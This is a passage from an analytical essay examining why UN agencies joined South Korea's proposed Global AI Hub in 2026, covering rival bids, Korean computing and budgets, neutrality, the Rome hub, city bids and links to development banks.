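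The newspaper's account omits the sums, the dates, which organisation received the offers and who compared them. Unlike the Green Climate Fund, the hub had no board to choose between bids, and it is hard to see how seven countries could have bid for it when one of them had only just come up with the idea.

Six other governments would also have had only about four and a half months, between the APEC summit and the letter, to learn of the plan, decide that they wanted the hub and offer large sums for it. They could have made these offers privately, but large payments by Switzerland, Japan or India would eventually have to appear in a public budget.

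The United States is the least likely bidder. It was leaving or defunding 66 international bodies and owed the ILO more than $200 million, and a month before the letter its chief delegate in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI outright. It might have wanted UN agencies to use American AI, but that would not require paying to host them. The officials also said that senior White House officials had called the Korean plan innovative, which a rival bidder would be unlikely to do. Kim met Vice President JD Vance at the White House on 12 March, but The Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Meets U.S. Vice President Vance* (2026) describes a conversation about Korean investment in the United States.

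Switzerland is a more believable rival, because it would not want the AI work of the Geneva agencies to leave. It was also building up its own role. On 19 February 2026 its president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the 2027 AI summit, according to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026). But the officials list Parmelin among those who found the Korean plan innovative. The Korean news agency Yonhap's report of his call with Kim, carried by the Lao news agency KPL, does not mention a Swiss bid. It says Kim asked Switzerland to take an interest in the hub, which would be odd if Switzerland had just lost the hub to South Korea. However, Kim's office supplied the account and might have left out anything awkward.

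Other countries on the list had AI projects of their own. India hosted the AI summit in February 2026, and the Emirates will host the one in 2028, according to ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026). China was preparing its organisation in Shanghai. These projects show that the governments wanted influence over AI, but not that any of them wanted this hub, and a government with its own project needed it less.

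The UN side doesn't mention competitors either. The ITU's note on the Seoul launch praises the initiative but refers to no rival offers, and neither do Houngbo's two reported remarks. This is weak evidence that no other country made an offer, because agencies rarely embarrass governments they have turned down. Newspapers in Tokyo, Beijing, Delhi or Abu Dhabi may also have reported offers that the Korean and English-language press missed.

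More plausibly, several of the six countries may have offered to pay for AI work at individual UN agencies, as governments often do for projects they like. A Korean negotiator who heard of such offers could sincerely describe them as rival bids. In that case, South Korea did face competition for the agencies' attention, but no other country was bidding for a joint platform.

A smaller offer can also win if it is more reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that one government promises an agency $100 million and South Korea promises $40 million, and the agency puts the chance of receiving the money at 30 per cent and 90 per cent respectively. The expected value of the Korean offer is $36 million, compared with $30 million for the larger one. Reliability could explain a preference for South Korea over the United States, but could hardly explain one over Switzerland or Japan. South Korea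 would have needed a better plan than those two, but the first stage of its plan closely resembled the AI hub that the UN's own computing centre had opened in 2025.

### What South Korea had to offer

UN agencies need time on computers, and South Korea was buying a great many. Late in 2025 the American company Nvidia agreed to supply 260,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, to the Korean government and companies such as Samsung and Naver, according to the Seoul daily Segye Ilbo. The government's share was 50,000. South Korea's chip industry is more famous but less relevant to UN agencies, which do not need a chip factory. Samsung and another Korean company, SK hynix, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

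Even a small share of South Korea's computing capacity would be useful to the agencies. By October 2026 the government had 35,000 processors, according to a column by Kim Kyung-jin, a former member of parliament, *[김경진의 AI전략노트]〈38〉AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* (2026). If it lent the hub 1 per cent of them, or 350, and we assume that renting one elsewhere costs $2.50 an hour, a year's use would be worth 350 × 8,760 × $2.50, or about $7.7 million. Computing time could therefore be a large gift that required little new cash. But Breeze in Busan points out that South Korea built this capacity for itself, and would need access rules that international organisations trusted before they could rely on it.

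The government was also spending heavily on AI. Kim Dong-won reports in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (2026) that the science ministry's 2027 budget, which parliament passed on 2 December 2026, includes a record 9.4 trillion won for AI. Kim Kyung-jin notes that this is less than 1 per cent of what Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together planned to invest in 2026, which was more than 1,000 trillion won. The gap is a serious handicap in competing to build the strongest models, but it matters much less for a hub that maps flood damage or helps a health ministry test software.

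South Korea doesn't stand out for technical strength among the countries the officials named. The United States and China are far ahead of it. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung’s AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025), from an Australian security institute, ranks India third for high-impact research in AI technologies and South Korea between fourth and eleventh, depending on the technology. It also ranks South Korea fourth from last among the rich OECD countries at keeping its AI experts. A hub could give some of them a reason to stay, but that would benefit South Korea rather than attract the WHO.

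South Korea also had a new AI law, the AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. Breeze in Busan argues that the law helps because it gives AI policy an established place in the Korean state, defines responsibilities, and supports research and testing, but warns that a national law alone does not earn the trust of international organisations. The act may matter even less than that, because a host-country agreement normally shields an international body from much of the host's domestic regulation, so the agencies would care more about the terms of the agreement.

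South Korea's diplomatic record is more relevant. The country hosted an AI summit in Seoul in 2024 and helped start a series of summits on the military use of AI. With the Netherlands, it also sponsors the UN's only resolution on that subject, which the UN adopted for the third year in a row in autumn 2026, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) on the Korean government's website. Korean diplomats therefore knew how to build support for an AI proposal at the UN. They could also point to the World Bank, which had already brought AI work to the country by opening an AI and digital knowledge centre in Songdo in December 2025, according to Digital Today.

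### Earlier gifts and useful friends

South Korea was already funding the agencies' work before it asked for their support for an AI hub. On 10 April 2025 it added $2.8 million to its partnership programme with the ILO, bringing the 2024–26 total to $11.95 million, according to DevelopmentAid. The increase, about 31 per cent, came while the ILO was losing staff because of American funding cuts. UNDP had also run a policy centre in Seoul with Korean support since 2011.

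South Korea's contributions to the ILO were small beside the unpaid American dues, but when Houngbo met Lee in May 2026, he thanked him for them and said South Korea was among the ILO's ten largest contributors. Lee said he hoped the ILO would therefore make good use of talented Koreans, and Houngbo agreed with a smile. South Korea did not buy a signature with its $11.95 million, but an agency head has reason to say yes when a reliable donor asks for something easy to grant. Other rich countries also fund UN agencies, so past contributions can explain why the ILO was receptive, but not why this proposal came from Seoul.

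Cha Ji-ho may be part of that explanation. He is a physician who worked with refugees and North Korean defectors before he entered politics. His PMAC 2025 conference biography, *Jiho Cha*, lists Médecins Sans Frontières, the University of Manchester, the WHO and the IOM among the organisations he has worked for. The WHO and the IOM both signed the letter. The officials said he used friendships from Manchester and Médecins Sans Frontières to reach senior people at the UN.

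Cha Jiho also had a message that suited the UN agencies. In a February 2026 interview with The Asia Business Daily, *Cha Jiho* (2026), he called for a society that "converts wealth created by technology into universal welfare". The head of a health or labour agency can support that more easily than a plan to sell Korean robots. The idea came from the governing party's domestic programme, the "AI basic society", which holds that the state should secure access to AI for everyone.

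Most of the evidence for Cha's importance comes from political allies who shared in the success. President Lee publicly praised him the day after the signing, and The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presents Plaque of Appreciation to Jiho Cha* reports that the presidential office credited him with close consultations throughout the process. His career makes it plausible that he could get a meeting at the WHO or the IOM, but it doesn't explain why the ITU or the WFP signed. Switzerland also has many former UN officials, so having one doesn't set South Korea apart.

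### How independent is South Korea?

Cha's office said the agencies saw South Korea as a place to share data safely without depending on the United States or China. Breeze in Busan had already rejected the idea that a US ally could be neutral, and events in June 2026 strengthened its objection.

On 12 June, three weeks after the hub's launch ceremony, the US Commerce Department imposed an export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the newest models from the American company Anthropic. According to Kim Kyung-jin, South Korea's internet security agency and several Korean chip and telecommunications companies had been using the models through a joint programme called Project Glasswing and lost access overnight. The United States lifted the control after 18 days. Kim concludes that Washington can cut off an ally's access to the best models at any time. He has a reason to stress this danger,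 because he wants the state and companies to pool their processors and build a Korean frontier model, but the facts he describes support his conclusion.

The agencies could not have known about this in March, but it still bears on the claim because the dependence already existed when they signed, and a hub could inherit it. If the hub's tools ran on an American model over the internet, a similar order could cut them off during an emergency. A model downloaded onto the hub's own machines would keep working, as would processors already installed, but the hub would need American approval to replace or add processors if Washington restricted chip exports. A 2018 American law also lets US authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are abroad, so sensitive files about migrants would be safer on machines run by the hub or a Korean company.

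To reduce dependence on American and Chinese AI models, the Korean government's "sovereign AI" programme pays Korean companies to develop alternatives. The finalists receive more than 200 billion won of public support, according to 헤럴드경제, a Korean business daily. The hub could use these models if they are good enough, but they would run largely on Nvidia's processors, and the agencies would replace some dependence on American companies with dependence on Korean ones. Breeze in Busan argues that the hub should keep its distance from efforts to promote Korean industry. Kim Dong-hwan, a company head who wrote a column on the hub for ETNews, wanted it to bring Korean firms more business.

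South Korea's leaders have made little effort to appear neutral outside the UN. In San Francisco on 24 July, Lee promised technology executives that South Korea would become "irreplaceable" in AI supply chains (Nguyen, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*, 2026). At a newspaper discussion in November, Kim Sung-han said Seoul should consult Washington about any AI cooperation with China (Nam, *[ROUNDTABLE] Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI*, 2026). Another participant, Lee Do-kyung, wanted the country to become a forward base for producing and maintaining the AI systems of the United States and its allies (Nam, *[ROUNDTABLE] Korea's blueprint*, 2026). Neither was stating government policy, but an agency that works in China would notice that the debate in Seoul is partly about how closely to follow Washington.

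If the agencies had wanted the most neutral host, they would have stayed in Switzerland. India would also have had a good claim, since it has no treaty alliance with the United States or China. Other governments make offers similar to South Korea's. At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected international control of AI, while French president Emmanuel Macron called for joint investment so that countries would not become vassals of the United States or China (헤럴드경제 미주판, *미 “규제 반대”·유럽 “제3의 길”…유엔 달군 AI 패권 전쟁*, 2026).

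South Korea's alliance with the United States may even have helped. An AI platform in China would have alarmed Washington, and the ITU in particular had reason to avoid another quarrel with the US delegation. A platform for practical work in an allied country was much less provocative. This is a reasonable case for choosing South Korea over China, but it contradicts the claim that South Korea depends on neither power.

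### The hub in Rome

Italy set up an AI hub with one of the six agencies before South Korea did. UNDP and Italy's industry ministry launched the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome in 2025 and lead it jointly. Italy had promoted the project while it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2024, and the G7 endorsed it. Much like the Korean hub, it began with a government that wanted a role in AI, had money to offer and knew which UN agency could use the money.

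The two hubs have developed differently since then. The comparison below is based on UNDP's account of the Rome hub and the joint vision for the Korean one.

| | Rome | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Main partners | UNDP and Italy's industry ministry | South Korea and six agencies in March 2026, nine by May |
| International backing | G7 endorsement | A letter of intent and a joint vision |
| Region served | Africa | Developing countries generally |
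| Money for projects | A dedicated fund for investing with African partners | Possible link to a development banks' hub |
| Work | Farming, languages, education, data centres | Policy support, shared data and models, new tools |

The Rome hub has a narrower purpose, so it is easier to see what UNDP gains. One partner is DeepLeaf, a Moroccan company whose AI detects problems in crops. DeepLeaf opened its basic model so founders elsewhere in Africa could build tools for their own crops, and UNDP says the result now reaches millions of farmers. Another partner, the Tunisian company NextAV, uses AI to sharpen public satellite images. It is testing the method with Terna, which runs Italy's electricity grid and wants to use the images to plan and monitor its lines. UNDP brings its contacts with African governments, Italy brings money and companies, and Italian firms gain partners in new markets.

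Before any Korean minister had gone to Geneva, UNDP was therefore already willing to work on AI in a country that asked and could pay. It did not have to choose between Italy and South Korea. It kept the Rome hub after signing the Korean letter, and a letter of intent would not stop it from making a third arrangement elsewhere. South Korea stood out because it invited many agencies at once. Italy had asked for one partner and a programme for Africa, and no other government is on record as proposing a joint platform like the Korean one.

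In August 2026, five months after the six agencies signed the letter, Park Soo-hyun, the governor of South Korea's Chungcheongnam-do province, travelled to Rome to learn how the Italian hub worked. He said his province hoped for a formal partnership with it. South Korea did not yet have a working AI hub with a UN agency that he could visit.

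## Do the hub's terms and progress fit the explanations?

By early December 2026, almost nine months after the letter, South Korea had brought three more UN agencies and several development banks into the project. It had not chosen a city, published a separate budget for the hub or announced a binding agreement with any agency. Most of the terms that would show what the agencies wanted (posts, premises, computers, legal powers) were still undecided, but the few known facts fit some explanations better than others.

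### The declaration of 21 May

Nine weeks after the signing in Geneva, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok held a larger ceremony at a hotel in Seoul. Digital Today lists nine international organisations that took part: the six signatories, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the refugee agency UNHCR and the children's agency UNICEF. Five multilateral development banks also attended: the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration.

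The joint vision gave the hub three functions: helping developing countries adopt AI, sharing data and models, and building tools. A single project could involve all three.

Suppose UNHCR wants to decide which refugee families need new shelter, using the WFP's software for finding storm-damaged buildings. The WFP would share its model and labelled photographs. Engineers at the hub would retrain the model on pictures of refugee camps and check its results against counts on the ground. Hub staff would then write guidance on what error rate a disaster ministry should accept before relying on the tool. Only the guidance resembles rule-making, and the ministry could ignore it.

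The participants planned to settle the details in working groups and carry them out in phases. South Korea aimed to have the hub fully operating in 2027.

The ILO, the IOM, the ITU and UNDP sent their heads to Seoul. A photograph with 박's June report shows more junior representatives of UNHCR, UNICEF, UNEP and the WFP, and nobody from the WHO, which may be because the WHO normally holds its annual assembly in Geneva in the second half of May. If American cuts had been the main reason agencies turned to Seoul, the WFP and UNICEF, which rely on voluntary contributions, would have had more reason to send their leaders than the ITU did. But leaders' schedules are weak evidence, and the ILO's head also met the Korean president and labour minister that week.

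### Three later arrivals

UNICEF was on Kim's itinerary in March but did not sign then, so it may have needed more time or persuasion. UNEP, UNHCR and UNICEF do not seem to have explained publicly why they joined.

South Korea had its own reason to want UNEP and UNHCR to join. Its officials describe the hub as a response to problems of climate, health, food, jobs and refugees. None of the March signatories works mainly on climate, and the IOM shares responsibility for displaced people with UNHCR. Once UNEP and UNHCR joined, South Korea had a specialist agency for each of these problems.

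Each of the usual explanations can account for part of this. UNHCR and UNICEF depend almost entirely on voluntary contributions, so they had reason to please a donor. UNHCR also had far more AI experiments than working tools, and may have wanted help finishing them. The governance explanation fits worst, because none of the three newcomers mainly sets technical standards. UNESCO and the UN's digital office, which help run the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, were absent again in May. So were UN Women and the UN Population Fund, which are both on the US withdrawal list.

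The quick growth from six agencies to nine also fits the simplest explanation, that agencies joined because South Korea asked and joining required little of them. An attractive offer would explain the growth equally well, so the growth does little to show which explanation is right.

It is unclear what the newcomers signed. 헤럴드경제 reported in November that nine organisations had signed letters of intent in the first half of the year. In his July ETNews column, Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru wrote that six agencies signed and nine attended the ceremony. The three newcomers may have signed separately, or the newspaper may have merged the two events.

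### Korean money beside the American loss

The only sum the government is known to have set aside specifically for the hub in 2026 was the 500 million won for choosing a site. That was worth about $365,000 at about 1,370 won to the dollar, the rate implied when The Korea Times' *Korea proposes 2027 ODA budget at $4.6 bil* (2026) converts 6.3 trillion won of planned development aid into $4.6 billion.

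Before the WHO lost its US funding, the United States was paying it about $681 million a year in dues and voluntary contributions. The Korean sum is about 0.05 per cent of that, and it paid for a Korean selection process rather than going to the agencies.

The 2027 budget should contain more, but the amount is hard to find. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that the science ministry put the hub under a 1.17 trillion won heading, "AI inclusive society", together with AI universities and new graduate schools. The report gives no separate figure for the hub.

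The breakdown in 장 (2026), *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*, allows a rough estimate. The table rests on the assumption that all the programmes 장 describes after the heading belong under that heading.

| Programme (billion won) | 2026 | 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-centred universities | 118.0 | 185.0 | 67.0 |
| Training in applied AI | 21.0 | 93.6 | 72.6 |
| Early-career researchers | 34.0 | 54.0 | 20.0 |
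| Tools for public use of AI | 12.5 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| Smart villages | 88.7 | 106.4 | 17.7 |
| National AI contest | 13.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| Everything else, including the hub | 687.2 | 697.6 | 10.4 |
| Whole heading | 974.4 | 1,170.7 | 196.3 |

Unless the ministry cut other programmes to make room, the hub therefore had to share about 10.4 billion won ($7.6 million) of new money with the new graduate schools and anything else under the heading. Even if all of that went to the hub, and the hub passed it all to the WHO, it would cover only 1.1 per cent of the WHO's yearly loss of American money, and nine agencies would have to share it. Other ministries or the host city could add to the sum, but South Korea could not plausibly fill the gap, because replacing the WHO's American money alone would take about 15 per cent of all the aid South Korea planned to give in 2027.

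If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, the same $7.6 million would pay for 38 of them, about four times as many people as the IOM has on its central AI team. Korean money on this scale is too little to fix an agency's budget problems, but it could change how much AI work the agency does. This counts against the strong form of the budget explanation and somewhat in favour of the expertise explanation.

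It is also close to what South Korea normally spends on such partnerships. Its programme with the ILO comes to about $4 million a year. According to a statement by the African Development Bank in allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026), South Korea has paid $132.82 million into a trust fund with the bank since 2006. That is roughly $6.6 million a year. An agency that knew this record would not have expected South Korea to replace the United States.

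Parliament left the ministry's AI total unchanged when it passed the budget on 2 December, as 김동원 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. This suggests, but does not prove, that the hub's share survived.

By then the project had also continued after two of its sponsors left office. Kim Min-seok was no longer prime minister by 23 July, when his successor, Han Seong-sook, chaired the meeting on the aid budget. Koo Yun-cheol, the finance minister who had called for a UN AI headquarters in 2025, had left the post by late October. This continuity could somewhat reassure an agency worried that Korean support depended on a few politicians.

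### Choosing a city

The science ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a public body that carries out digital policy, are in charge of choosing the site, and the government set up a new unit for the work. The ministry plans an open competition. The city of Incheon expects a call for bids in December 2026, proposals in January and a decision around February 2027 (김도은, 2026, *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*).

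That leaves little time for full operation in 2027. After the Green Climate Fund's board chose Songdo, the headquarters agreement took eight months and the secretariat opened after fourteen. At the same pace, a choice in February 2027 would lead to an agreement in October 2027 and an opening in April 2028. The government could go faster by negotiating with the agencies before it picks a city or by starting in temporary offices, but the hub still has no board or legal existence.

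Three of the bids show what cities think the agencies want.

Incheon emphasises its experience with the international organisations already in Songdo and promises to let the hub test tools in the city's airport, port and smart-city districts. The city held a rally for its bid on 30 November with about 100 guests, including staff of international organisations.

The local daily Busan Ilbo reports that Busan plans to have offices ready for the hub in its Centum City district in 2027 and a dedicated site in a tower there by 2030. The city also promises housing and computing from local data centres. It has signed up partners including Intel's Korean arm, a bank, a university and an international school. The school would matter to foreign staff with children.

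Gwangju, in the south-west, has a public AI data centre with more than 2,500 processors. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Should Leap Forward as a Hub for International Cooperation* summarises a proposal by the city's policy institute for a data platform and AI training for UN agencies, with land and help with running costs to attract them. The institute also acknowledges some gaps, including too few international schools and an airport at Muan that is not yet back to normal operation.

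The most interesting part of the Gwangju proposal is a plan to attract an Asia-Pacific hub of UNICC, the UN's own computing centre. A Korean subsidy could make UNICC's AI services affordable to the agencies without creating a second shared platform. But the plan would give South Korea a smaller role than the government has advertised, and there is no sign that the ministry has adopted it.

All these offers come from Korean cities, and none is evidence that an agency asked for free offices or computers. It is also unclear what part the agencies will have in the ministry's decision.

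### Posts, computers and standards

The November accounts describe the hub as an international campus built around resident agency staff, but none gives the number of posts or the outcome of the staffing talks under way in May.

The hub looks like a cluster of branch offices rather than a new international organisation. Several agencies would place their own people on one campus. In an October report, 홍 describes a platform that goes beyond a single organisation and writes that the government was working to open an office in South Korea. This arrangement would spare the agencies a long fight among UN member states over founding a new body. On 19 October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told foreign ministers that the hub would launch soon (박, in a report on that day's summit). No city had been chosen, so he may have meant the office or a formal founding rather than the campus.

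The table sets the possible terms beside the explanation that each would support.

| Term | Explanation it would support | What was known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea pays agency salaries | Budget | The sides were discussing staff numbers in May; no public commitment on pay |
| Free premises | Budget | Busan plans offices; Gwangju's institute recommends land and running costs |
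| Korean engineers work for the agencies | Expertise | The Korean share of staff was under negotiation |
| Free computing | Expertise, and partly budget | Busan and Gwangju offer it as part of their bids |
| Power to set AI standards | Governance | The vision mentions standards and guidelines; no announced mandate |

A campus staffed by the agencies fits badly with the claim that they had no experts. An agency without specialists would have nobody useful to send and would want South Korea to send people to it. But the agencies might send project managers who know about food aid or labour law and leave the engineering to Koreans. That could explain the argument over the Korean share of posts, though South Korea could equally want the jobs for its own graduates.

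Knowing whose salaries South Korea pays would explain more about the hub's purpose than headcounts would. If South Korea pays for an ILO lawyer who already works in Geneva, it relieves the ILO's budget. If it pays for a machine-learning engineer whom the ILO never employed, the ILO gains a skill but its deficit stays the same. A published staffing plan would let readers tell these cases apart.

The government's plans for its processors suggest that sharing them with the UN was not a priority. 장 reports that the government intends to use 7,000 processors it already has, 8,000 rented from the private sector and 10,000 new ones from Nvidia to build a leading Korean AI model. It could still lend some to the hub, since the agencies' needs would be small by comparison, but nobody has announced such a loan. The government could easily have promised one if the agencies had insisted.

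Sources differ on the hub's role in standards. 홍 describes a hub meant to lead global AI norms, and Kim Dong-hwan's column proposes using it to draw up ethical principles and safety tests. In the November accounts, the campus would be a place to discuss policies and standards. Discussion requires no new authority, so the known terms support the governance explanation least.

### The development banks' hub

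The government wants to link the Global AI Hub to a second hub, for the development banks. In October the new finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, said South Korea was working with six banks to bring their AI cooperation centres together in the country, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). Five banks had taken part in May, and the sixth is probably the African Development Bank, which signed a letter of intent with South Korea on 9 September for a Korea-Africa AI hub.

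By the bank's account, that letter settles more terms than the UN agencies' letter did. Korean public and private institutions are to pay for the Korea-Africa hub, which the bank expects to be in South Korea. The two sides will review its progress over two years before considering a wider mandate.

Banks can fund the spread of a tool after a trial, which UN agencies usually lack the means to do. An agency might pay to test a crop-disease tool in one district, while a bank can lend a government enough to introduce it across a country. The African Development Bank says that about $50 million of Korean trust-fund money, spent on technical advice and preparing projects, has helped to finance more than 40 operations worth over $6 billion, or about $120 of projects for every dollar from Korea. The ratio overstates the effect of the Korean money, since many of the projects might have gone ahead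 without it, but it shows why a small grant can matter more when a lender can finance the work that follows.

The loans would not fill an agency's own deficit, but an agency could earn money if a borrowing government hired it to carry out part of a project. UNDP and the WFP, which are used to running projects for others, have more to gain from this than the ILO. The prospect of such work may have made the hub more attractive to them by May, but the banks had no reported part in the March letter.

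The development banks' interest suggests that a budget crisis isn't necessary to explain why the UN agencies accepted South Korea's invitation. The banks need Korean money much less, because they earn income from their loans and depend less on yearly contributions than UNICEF or the WFP do. Yet the World Bank was already running an AI centre in South Korea before the letter.

### Local and industrial interests

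Agencies that join the hub have to work with a host that wants something in return. Incheon has set up four groups of companies, universities and public bodies to support its bid. One is to open the airport and port as test sites. Another is to help tools that pass the tests with standardisation, commercialisation and investment, so that they reach local industry and foreign markets (헤럴드경제). Gwangju's institute argues that the city can no longer attract enough companies and jobs by competing only within South Korea, and calls the UN hub a breakthrough for the city's AI industry.

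Competition between cities should lower the agencies' costs, because each city has reason to offer cheaper offices and more computing than its rivals. But the choice of city could skew what the hub works on, since staff under pressure to show early results would tend to choose problems that the host city can already solve. A port city, for example, has the data, companies and test sites for shipping software, which would suit the WFP's supply chains but do little for an ILO project on informal workers.

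The link to the banks could make a conflict of interest worse. Agencies at the hub would identify a need, perhaps with Korean engineers, and test a Korean company's tool against it. A bank might then lend a government money to buy such a tool. The people who described the need would have shaped the seller's market. Open tenders reduce this risk, but a company that helped write the specification still starts with an advantage.

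The government has responded mainly by separating the projects. ETNews reported in July that the government's plan for an Asia-Pacific AI hub, with its own budget and regulatory changes, was separate from the hub for UN agencies. In September the government chose seven regional zones for that plan, which are meant to attract foreign talent and companies and help Korean AI firms expand abroad (이 (2026), in *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로*). This gives Korean industry its own project, and some regions that lose the UN hub will still get a zone. An open competition also partly addresses regional rivalry, since each city has to submit a proposal that others can compare with their own.

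The separation may not hold in practice. The science ministry, which runs the competition for the UN hub, also controls more than half of the government's AI spending, and Korean companies want that spending to bring them customers. When parliament passed the 2027 budget, Kim Dong-hwan told Kim Dong-won that the government should create early demand for AI. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wanted the state to be the first customer of Korean AI companies so that start-ups could show sales. Both were talking about the domestic market, but a UN agency would be an even more impressive first customer.

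The agencies could protect themselves in a host-country agreement by reserving the right to run their own tenders, use models from any country and keep control of their data. South Korea had not announced such an agreement with any of them by early December.
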